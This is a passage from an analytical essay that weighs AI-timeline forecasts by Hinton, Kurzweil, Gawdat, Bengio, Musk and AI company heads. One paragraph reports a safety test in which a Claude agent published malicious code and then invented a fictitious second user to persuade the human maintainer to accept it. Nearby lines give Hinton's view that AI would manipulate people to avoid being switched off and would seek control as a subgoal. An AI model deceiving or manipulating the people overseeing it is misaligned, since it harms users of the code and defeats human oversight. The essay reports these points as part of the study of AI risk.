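In symbols, if copy *i* calculates the gradient gᵢ (the list of how much its error would rise as each weight rises), then all N copies move from the old weights w to w − η(g₁ + … + g_N)/N, where η sets the size of the step. Suppose there are two copies and one weight is 0.50. Based on its own data, one copy would increase the weight by 0.04 and the other would decrease it by 0.02. The average is an increase of 0.01, so both copies change the weight to 0.51, and each has learned something from the other's data.

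This works only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. People's brains don't have matching connections, so one person cannot add another's changes to their own. Hinton said in a May 2023 talk that he has to go through "a long, painful process" to teach somebody the quantum mechanics he knows (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

AI companies do train large models this way, spreading the data over thousands of chips. But Hinton overstates the effect in another Fortune (2023) article, where he compares the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. If only one copy in 10,000 produces a particular change, averaging divides that change by 10,000. Engineers can compensate by taking larger steps, but only up to a point. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that beyond a certain amount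 of data per step, adding more speeds up learning very little. The copies also share changes only during training, so what one user tells a chatbot does not automatically reach the other copies.

### A trillion weights and one sentence

Hinton also compares how much information learners pass to each other. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their changes. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

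An English sentence of 20 words has about 120 characters. A computer would normally store it in 960 bits, but English is so predictable that the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated its information content at about one bit per character, or 120 bits here. At a middle figure of 300 bits per sentence, one exchange between copies equals 3.3 billion sentences. A person saying one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 500 years to say them all.

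But a large message can contain little new information. A copy that has read one page cannot have learned more from it than the page contains, even if it then sends out a trillion numbers. In 2017, Yujun Lin, Song Han and colleagues showed how redundant these messages can be by shrinking them 270 to 600 times without making the networks they tested less accurate. A 600-fold cut would still leave the equivalent of over five million sentences, so the advantage would remain, but it would be less than a hundredth of the claimed size.

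More importantly, digital minds save study time. Someone can e-mail a physics textbook to a friend in a second, but the friend will still need a year to learn it. Once one copy of a digital mind has worked through the textbook, the others get the resulting changes to their weights and don't have to read it.

### Mortal computation

Hinton arrived at this argument while trying to make AI use less energy. Digital computers use a lot of power to make every chip give exactly the same result. He wanted to give up that uniformity and let each chip compute with its own physical quirks, roughly as a brain does. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip for training AI can draw several hundred.

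Such a chip would have to learn its own weights, because no two chips are exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that learning can work around these differences, but the resulting network suits only the hardware it learned on. Hinton calls this mortal computation. "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge," he wrote in the abstract for a lecture in Cambridge, CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

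A younger mortal computer can still learn from an older one by imitating its outputs. Hinton helped introduce this method for digital networks in 2015 under the name distillation. If a network gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a dog and a 9% probability of showing a wolf, a student network trained to match those probabilities also learns that dogs look like wolves. A child learns less from a parent who just says "dog". Even so, Hinton considers teaching by imitation slow and painful compared with averaging weights.

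On this view, the brain is a mortal computer. It uses little energy, but nobody can copy what it knows. Digital systems use more energy but can share everything they learn. In *Frontiers of AI*, justunsix notes Hinton's conclusion from a 2025 talk that digital computation is the better choice if the energy is available. Digital systems can also outlast their hardware. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," Hinton said in the talk that Brown describes. If a machine is lost, anyone who has kept the weights can load them onto another one.

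Human culture is a partial substitute for immortality, since it outlives the brains that produced it. Machines have the greatest advantage when one model is compared with one person. Compared with a civilisation that has libraries, their advantage is mainly that each copy can hold so much of what those libraries contain at once.

### Connections in brains and models

In the CBS interview, Hinton estimated that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet he said the chatbots knew far more. He concluded that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". In his May 2023 talk, he said chatbots knew a thousand times as much as a person. Together, these figures would mean that chatbots held 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain.

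This is the weakest part of his case. A connection in a brain does more than hold one number, and much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. "Knows more" here also means knowing more of the kind of facts that people write down, which leaves out what they learn by seeing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has estimated how much data a child takes in through its eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each of the two million fibres of the optic nerves carries about 10 bytes a second. The total is roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text used to train a large language model of 2024.

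LeCun's count has the same fault as the trillion bits, because most of what reaches the eye is redundant. But it suggests another explanation for the chatbots' knowledge. They may know more facts than the child because they learned from text, which is full of facts, while the child was learning how objects fall and what faces mean. If so, Hinton's comparison mostly reflects what each has studied, and is little evidence of which has the better method of learning.

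The critic Gary Marcus made a related complaint in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* soon after the broadcast. He pointed out that a chatbot could learn that Tom Cruise was the son of Mary Pfeiffer and be unable to work out that Mary Pfeiffer was his mother. A fact that a model can use in only one direction is less valuable than one it understands, but a count of facts treats them the same. Such errors are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but in 2023 they were a fair answer to Hinton's claim that the chatbots understood.

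### Why the argument gives no date

The argument from shared weights supports the claim that AI *can* overtake people, because once a digital system learns about as well as a person does, it can pool the experience of thousands of copies and surpass them. But the argument can't be used to predict when this will happen. Engineers were already training networks across many machines in 2012, and sharing weights was just as possible then, yet no network could hold a conversation, and none was more intelligent than a person. Hinton bases his dates mainly on seeing what models such as GPT-4 could do.

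The argument was also familiar to AI safety researchers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists easy copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds, and Ngo's version of the second-species argument also relies on them. Bengio, who became a prominent safety researcher in 2023, argued that year that a machine with human-level methods of learning would exceed people more or less automatically, because computers can exchange what they learn much faster. Hinton's main contribution was his authority as someone who had spent his life building these systems and had not expected to reach this conclusion.

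Some safety researchers are now more alarmed than Hinton is. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, spoke alongside him in Toronto in November 2026 and said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano described a safety test in which a Claude agent published malicious code, then invented a second user to persuade the software's human maintainer that the code was acceptable. In 2023 Hinton had said that people could not count on switching AI off because it would learn to manipulate them. The test is evidence that AI will try to manipulate people, but it doesn't show how often this would work on people who were on their guard.

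LeCun rejects both Hinton's forecast and his fears about AI. He argues that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that more text will not supply them. He also argues that the desire to dominate evolved in some social animals and does not come with intelligence. Hinton replies that an AI need not want power for its own sake to seek it. He says an AI that can set its own subgoals would realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with almost any other goal.

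On the first point, recent events favour Hinton, at least for reasoning. On the day of his New York talk, an AI proved a result of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. Hinton used the proof to explain how models could improve with little new data. If a model reasons from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes, it has found a mistake it can learn from. This works well in mathematics, because a proof shows which belief is false. In other fields, the contradiction shows only that one of the beliefs is false, and the model may correct the wrong one.

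Marcus objected to Hinton's description of AI systems as "beings" in the New York talk. He replied that researchers were making interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. This objection matters for whether AI can suffer or deserves rights, but much less for the forecast, since a system could out-think people whether or not it experienced anything.

### Maternal care

Hinton often says that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. In the Nobel interview he could think of only one good example, a baby controlling its mother, and said that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". In August 2025 he drew on this example to propose that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them.

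The proposal had a mixed reception. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought it was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperation between humans and AI. LeCun was unexpectedly sympathetic and said Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan, in which engineers build AI so that it can only pursue the goals people give it, within limits such as empathy and submission to humans.

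Li's objection deserves more attention than it got. Mothers overrule their babies all the time for the babies' own good, but babies grow up, and humanity under a maternal AI never would. Hinton could answer that this is still much better than extinction, and as a fallback it probably is.

The harder problem is how to build maternal care into an AI. Evolution produced it over millions of years, and nobody knows how to write it into a network's weights. Hinton compares training an AI to bringing up a child, and suggests starting by not teaching it to read on the diaries of serial killers. But at the Toronto event he warned that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. Likewise, developers could reward an AI for behaving lovingly and get one that imitates loving behaviour without caring. Hinton told the New York audience that hardly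 anyone was putting much effort into solving this problem.

### The radiologists

Hinton's best-known failed forecast dates from 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, 55% more than in 2016.

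The forecast failed mostly because radiologists do more than read images. They also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Programs that did well on test images often did worse with another hospital's patients and scanners, and most of them looked for only a few conditions. Somebody also had to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. By October 2023 Hinton considered AI "comparable with radiologists" at understanding medical images. In 2025 he conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

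Critics have used the mistake against Hinton. Marcus opened his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* with it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, often cites radiology as a job that grew even as AI took over part of the work. In September 2026 he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang has a financial reason to play down the danger. In the interview that Constantin describes, Hinton answered that his 10% to 20% chance of human extinction was a warning about a serious risk, not a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a sound reason for caution if the 10% is about right, but it doesn't show where the 10% comes from. Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

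Hinton's forecast about radiology fits the distinction that Sarma and colleagues draw between a capability and its deployment. Building neural networks taught him a lot about what they might learn to do, but very little about how hospitals divide up work or handle legal liability. His forecasts about jobs therefore deserve no more weight than anyone else's, but his forecast that AI will surpass people is mostly about capability, where he is an expert.

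Hinton has misjudged the pace of AI progress in both directions. He told CBS that neural networks took about 50 years to work well, "much, much longer than I expected". He told the Nobel interviewer that he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off, and that he wished he had worried about it sooner.

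## Ray Kurzweil and Mo Gawdat: forecasts that name a date

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early text-reading machines and music synthesisers and now works at Google, has forecast since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. He also expects a "singularity" in 2045, when people will have merged with AI and change will be too fast for anyone who hasn't merged to follow. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he made the same point about shared learning as Hinton, two decades earlier, but he bases his dates on the price of computing.

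### From the price of computing to a year

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by computing speed per $1,000. This figure doubled every three years early in the century, every two years around 1960, and every year by the 1990s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this curve. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors came before chips, and Kurzweil expects another technology to take over when chips reach their limits.

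He explains the growth as feedback, since better computers help people design better computers. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both quantities then grow exponentially, which is the case r = 1 in the equation for an intelligence explosion. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = C₂NV, and W grows as an exponential of an exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly. The slip does not affect his dates, because he reads those off a curve fitted to the data.)

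The calculation for a single brain goes like this.

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection does 200 calculations per second. Multiplied together, that is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. On the fitted curve, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y are 10 to the power of 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11.
3. This gives 2.5 billion for the year 2000 and passes 2 × 10¹⁶ in late 2023.

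So $1,000 should have bought the computing capacity of a brain around 2023. Kurzweil dates the singularity with similar arithmetic for the whole world, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his 2005 book. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend $10¹² a year on computing. That is 10⁹ times $1,000, so each year's new computers would add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, as much as all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers would add 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

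The calculation doesn't show why a billion should be the threshold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that merging with AI will multiply people's intelligence a billionfold by 2045. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports a later talk in which he said a millionfold. If computing power doubles every year, the thousandfold difference between those figures amounts to about ten years of growth, yet the date has stayed at 2045.

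### The step from hardware to ability

Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain, first by scanning thin slices of frozen tissue and later by sending robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record every connection. He expected those robots by 2030, a year after his date for the human-level AI they were supposed to make possible. He allowed six years for software, between affordable hardware in 2023 and human-level AI in 2029, but offered no calculation for that figure.

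This is the weakest part of the forecast. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this kind of argument "Moore's law hence AI" in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They say it is valid only if the forecaster shows that AI needs no new insights. People can predict steady work fairly well, but they are bad at predicting when new ideas will come. As an example, Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone would estimate the time needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century. Because the problem was so old, they thought it probably wouldn't be solved soon.

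Kurzweil argues that even a large error in his brain estimate would move the date only a little. If computing power doubles yearly, a hundredfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. That is correct as long as hardware is what limits AI, but seven years is a lot for a forecast that names a single year. His 2024 book lowers the estimate to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. In 2023, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do very roughly that many, at the low precision that is enough for neural networks. The hardware was therefore about on time for his revised target, but on the order of a hundred times short of the original one.

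The economist John Quiggin doubted that fast progress in computing will spread to everything else. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. His copy had taken six weeks to reach him by post, about as long as a steamship would have needed a century earlier. He argued that computing had changed enormously, but transport had hardly changed and medicine had changed less than Kurzweil's readers might think. This objection matters more for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast than for his 2029 one. An AI can match people at thinking without progress in transport or medicine, but Kurzweil's singularity requires molecule-sized robots to connect living brains to computers.

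### 2029 seen from December 2026

With three years to go, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is no longer extreme. He told the podcast network TWiT that experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 had expected it to take 100 years. In 2024 he told Science Friday that most people now expected it sooner than he did. Kurzweil's date was 24 years away when Quiggin wrote his review and has not moved since, so Quiggin's subtitle is unfair to him in comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away.

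His description of what will arrive has changed. In some statements it is a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and has to say which is which. In others it is a machine that can do everything any human can do. He told TWiT that AGI means matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", a standard that no single human meets.

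The Turing test is the easiest of these to reach. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029, but their rules require two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. For expert-level work done on a computer, 2029 looks plausible, given how much AI research and programming AI already does, but current systems' uneven performance makes it far from certain. If "everything" includes plumbing and nursing, 2029 looks too early. Kurzweil seems to expect people to keep arguing about it until close to that date. "We really won't be convinced in 2026," he says in an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. "Maybe 2027, 2028."

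If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true, it would support his general view that more computing power makes AI possible. It would give less support to his calculation, because the leading models did not come from brain scans and companies train them in data centres that cost billions of dollars. He came closer to what happened in the 2001 essay when he wrote that he expected computers to learn to read in the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature.

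Kurzweil is much calmer than Hinton about what happens afterwards. He agrees that people will lose the power to pull the plug, but expects the superior intelligences to be humanity's "transcendent servants" and to spend only a trivial part of their ability on looking after unenhanced people. The law of accelerating returns gives no reason to expect this, because it is about how much machines can compute, while the second-species argument depends on what they would aim at.

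### How Kurzweil's earlier predictions did

Kurzweil has made unusually many dated predictions, so his record can serve as evidence about his method. He says that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct. To check his accuracy for *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong split the relevant part of Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of online volunteers put the figures at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

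The percentages depend a lot on how one counts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives the passage a score of 50% even though its only interesting claim was wrong. Many of the predictions also rest on the same assumptions, so one mistake about chips can make a dozen predictions about gadgets wrong. But bold predictions for ten years ahead will often fail, and a forecaster who gets a third of them right may still know something about the future.

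Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In a second round of grading, 34 volunteers rated about half of 105 statements plainly false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. He did especially badly on virtual reality. A reader of the first results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. If so, his record supports his 2029 forecast, which is mostly about software, more than his 2045 forecast, which depends on a revolution in medicine.

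### Gawdat's headline and Bengio's reply

Mo Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, before he wrote popular books about happiness and AI. In January 2022 the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported his forecasts that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. He also predicted that people would see 20,000 years of progress in the next 100 years.

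All three numbers also appear in Kurzweil's work, so Gawdat's agreement with him is not independent support for 2029. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Neither total means much, because nobody can measure a year of progress. "A billion times smarter" has the same problem, since the billion in Kurzweil's book is a ratio of calculations per second.

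Yoshua Bengio published his answer on his website on 24 January 2022, the day after the article. In *Superintelligence* (2022), which shares its main title with Bostrom's book, he wrote that the best AI researchers could not seriously make such predictions except as science fiction. They disagreed about the pace of progress and had no scientific basis for predicting it. Research can be stuck on one problem for decades, as physics has been on unifying its forces, or leap ahead after a breakthrough such as deep learning. He concluded that the more precise a predicted date is, the more one should distrust it. A shorter version appeared on 1 February as CTV News' *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain?* (2022).

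Bengio also objected that Gawdat had been an "office manager" at Google and so had no grounds for an opinion. This understates Gawdat's job, though the job did not qualify him to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a better test for forecasts by non-experts: whether the argument would be as convincing if Warren Buffett or the Unabomber had written it. Gawdat's numbers do poorly on that test too, because they rely on Kurzweil's calculation, which has the same gap between hardware and ability.

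Bengio would commit only to qualitative claims. He saw no reason why people could not build AI at least as smart as themselves, since brains are machines that we understand better and better. He was also confident that AI could be smarter than people, because it could have more data and memory and fewer of the biases that evolution left in us. He thought it far from certain that AI could be *wildly* smarter, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because those problems are just as hard for people, and a machine could become far better than us at science or strategy without solving the worst of them exactly.

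Bengio wanted governments to start regulating AI right away because nobody knew how fast it would advance. His argument is sound, and it also shows that distrust of dates is no reason for complacency, since people who think AI might not surpass human intelligence until 2100 usually can't rule out 2029 either.

ChatGPT came out ten months later. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Bengio recalls realising that AI had reached what Alan Turing saw as the threshold for machines that could overtake people. He then changed his work to study the risks. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He had thought superhuman AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023 he put it at 5 to 20 years. That range, roughly 2028 to 2043, included the year he had mocked in a headline.

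In early 2022 he had said that there was no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI. His later range did not contradict this, because a 15-year interval shows uncertainty that a single year would hide. But the arrival of a much better chatbot did not provide a theory of how fast AI would progress, so his new range was a judgement formed after a surprise, much like Hinton's.

### Simon, Minsky and Moravec

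People who distrust dated forecasts usually cite three famous failures, all listed in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky believed he had been misquoted, but he had written in 1967 that the problem of AI would be largely solved within a generation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected exponential growth in computing to produce humanlike computers by about 2010.

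Simon and Minsky were experts who had seen early programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, but they underestimated how much harder common sense would be. Moravec's case is the closest to Kurzweil's. According to the archive, the hardware he predicted arrived, but the abilities had not followed by 2010. More computing power later improved language models a great deal, so Moravec may have been wrong mainly about how long the software would take, which Kurzweil never calculated.

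An archive of incorrect predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out the ones that come true. Past failures also don't mean that every later predicted date is wrong. Finding a failure rate, or at least a pattern, requires a collection of predictions chosen without regard to their outcomes.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on MIRI's behalf and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 with an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If a forecast was about superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used its date unchanged.

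Forecasts made around the same time often differed by fifty years. Twenty-one of the 62 forecasts that the paper counted as expert placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 it counted as non-expert. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala therefore saw no sign that expertise helped, and pointed out that people making such forecasts don't get the regular feedback that experts learn from. They rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

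Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

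AI Impacts (2015) had sorted a cleaned-up version of the same data by the forecasters' field of work, and Armstrong later recalculated how far ahead each group's forecasts were. The last column below gives the median year by which AI becomes more likely than not, for forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
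| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are tiny, with six futurists and six others since 2000, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is hard to reconcile with the claim that background makes no difference. The gap doesn't show which group is right, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, but people who work on it may also know more.

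The cluster around 20 years remains, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists, which is a reason to suspect that some people choose a date near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them. But nobody can yet call a forecast wrong if it was made in 2010 for 2030. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people with startling views are keener to announce them. Forecasts that reach the newspapers, such as Gawdat's, come from these keener people.

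### Why 8,590 predictions do not give a date

The research firm AIMultiple pooled 8,590 predictions by scientists, entrepreneurs and users of forecasting sites, and a press story used the pool to offer an "exact date". Pooling cancels errors when many people independently estimate the same quantity, such as the weight of an ox. These people were estimating different things at different times, and many had read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their errors need not cancel.

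Suppose that in 2016, 100 researchers say machines will do every human job by 2060, and in 2025, 110 users of a website say AI will pass a set of exams by 2032. The median of the pooled forecasts is 2032. If 20 of the website's users had not answered, it would be 2060. The median would move by 28 years without anyone changing their opinion, and neither date would describe when one particular thing will happen.

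Much the same happens with real forecasts. AI Impacts reread the 95 or so statements in the MIRI collection in several reasonable ways and got medians of 2030, 2033 and 2037, with averages from 2040 to 2067. Armstrong's midpoint rule can date a forecast of AI "within about 100 years" 50 years earlier than a forecast of AI "in about 100 years", though the two forecasters probably mean the same thing. A few extreme entries also shift the average. One is Armstrong's own forecast, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He acknowledges it in *AI timeline prediction data* and no longer stands by it.

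## Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies

The most widely reported forecasts come from people who sell AI. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX and also develops AI models, Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. They can test models before release, so they may know things other forecasters don't. They also profit when investors and customers believe that very powerful AI is close.

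### Their words and dates

Musk gave his best-known forecast in April 2024 to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported it the next day. *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (NDTV, 2026) covers his remarks at Davos in January 2026, and *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) covers an interview with The Economist that July. He then posted two more forecasts on X, which appear in *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (Free Press Journal, 2026) and *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

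Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, quotes Altman's 2025 forecast from the German newspaper Die Welt. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes his 2026 remark to TIME. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected Anthropic's statements, and CNBC reported Hassabis's.

| Date | Forecaster | Words | Milestone | Year named |
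|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | One human | End of 2025 |
| April 2024 | Musk | "will probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | All humans together | 2029 |
| October 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI | 2026–2027 |
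| March 2025 | Hassabis | "over the next five to 10 years" | AGI that can do all that people can | 2030–2035 |
| September 2025 | Altman | "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" | Models that surpass people at some things | By 2030 |
| January 2026 | Musk | "smarter than any human by the end of this year" | One human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| January 2026 | Musk | "smarter than all of humanity collectively" | All humans together | 2030 or 2031 |
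| July 2026 | Musk | "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years" | All humans together | 2031 |
| August 2026 | Musk | "anything digital" and "at a superhuman level by the end of next year" | All work that needs only a computer | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Altman | "Now I think it may happen" | Superintelligence | None, but "short-term" |
| September 2026 | Musk | "beat all fields by the end of next year or maybe 2028" | Every field | End of 2027, or 2028 |

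Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 failed by his own account. At Davos on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline, he still placed the milestone in the future (PPC Land, *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk*, 2026).

Altman's forecast is weaker than the headline about it. A pocket calculator does things that people cannot do, so the forecast commits him to very little by 2030 unless "extraordinarily capable" means a lot. He also told Die Welt that within a couple of years AI would plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make alone, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. A year later, he told TIME that he had not thought the year before that superintelligence was on a short-term path. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he had raised his standard for superintelligence between them.

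Reprints make some of these forecasts look newer than they are. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, quotes Musk's "end of next year" from an interview "earlier this week". Fortune first published the article in April 2024 and ran it again in February 2025 with those words unchanged, so a reader of the second version would think Musk meant the end of 2026. Fortune also ran its article about Altman's "by 2030" twice, in September 2025 and June 2026. Both reprints give the original date only in a note at the end.

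### One human and all humans together

Musk usually gives two dates, one for an AI smarter than any single human and another, some years later, for AI smarter than all humans combined. Only the first is about the ability of a single system, though people often quote the two as one forecast. In April 2024 he described the second as a comparison between the total "sentient compute" of all AI and that of all humans. AI could pass the human total without any system getting smarter, if companies ran enough copies.

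A rough calculation can test the interval between his two dates. Suppose that at the end of 2025 somebody could run a million copies of an AI as good as the best human, each at ten times human speed. Together they would equal ten million people, and matching eight billion would take 800 times as much computing power. Musk said in the same interview that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, the 800-fold increase would take 2.9 years, which fits his date of 2029. If hardware only tripled each year, it would take about six years.

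But AI might become able to beat organised humanity in a conflict well before its total computing power matches that of eight billion people, or long afterwards. The human total counts everybody's thinking equally, including everyday thinking that wouldn't help in a conflict.

### Plotting Musk's dates

The forecasts can be plotted on a graph with the date of each statement along the bottom and the predicted year up the side. A diagonal line marks the present, where the two are equal. The gap is how far ahead the forecaster was looking, shown by a point's height above the diagonal.

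| Date of statement | Milestone | Year named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI better than people at everything | 2030–2040 | 13–23 years |
| April 2024 | Any one human | End of 2025 | 1.7 years |
| January 2026 | Any one human | End of 2026 (2027 at the latest) | 0.9 years (1.9) |
| September 2026 | Every field | End of 2027 (2028 at the latest) | 1.3 years (2.3) |
| April 2024 | All humans together | 2029 | 5 years |
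| January 2026 | All humans together | 2030 or 2031 | About 5 years |
| July 2026 | All humans together | 2031 | About 5 years |

Musk's predicted date for AI surpassing all humans together moved 27 months later in the 27 months between April 2024 and July 2026, so these points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. His forecasts for AI surpassing one human, or humans in every field, have receded at nearly the same rate since 2024. Over 29 months, they moved 24 months later if we use the earlier of his two dates, or 36 months if we use the later one. Before that, the predicted date had moved sharply earlier, from a midpoint of 2035 to the end of 2025.

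These two periods explain why reporters and critics describe the same record in opposite ways. Mehta writes that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking", which is true from 2017 to 2024. She also counts the Davos forecast as moving the date closer, although the date it gave was a year later than the one in the 2024 forecast. Marcus writes that Musk keeps making the same prediction with the dates "quietly moved back", which is true since 2024. Marcus treats "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital" as the same milestone, though they differ slightly. He says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each and got no reply.

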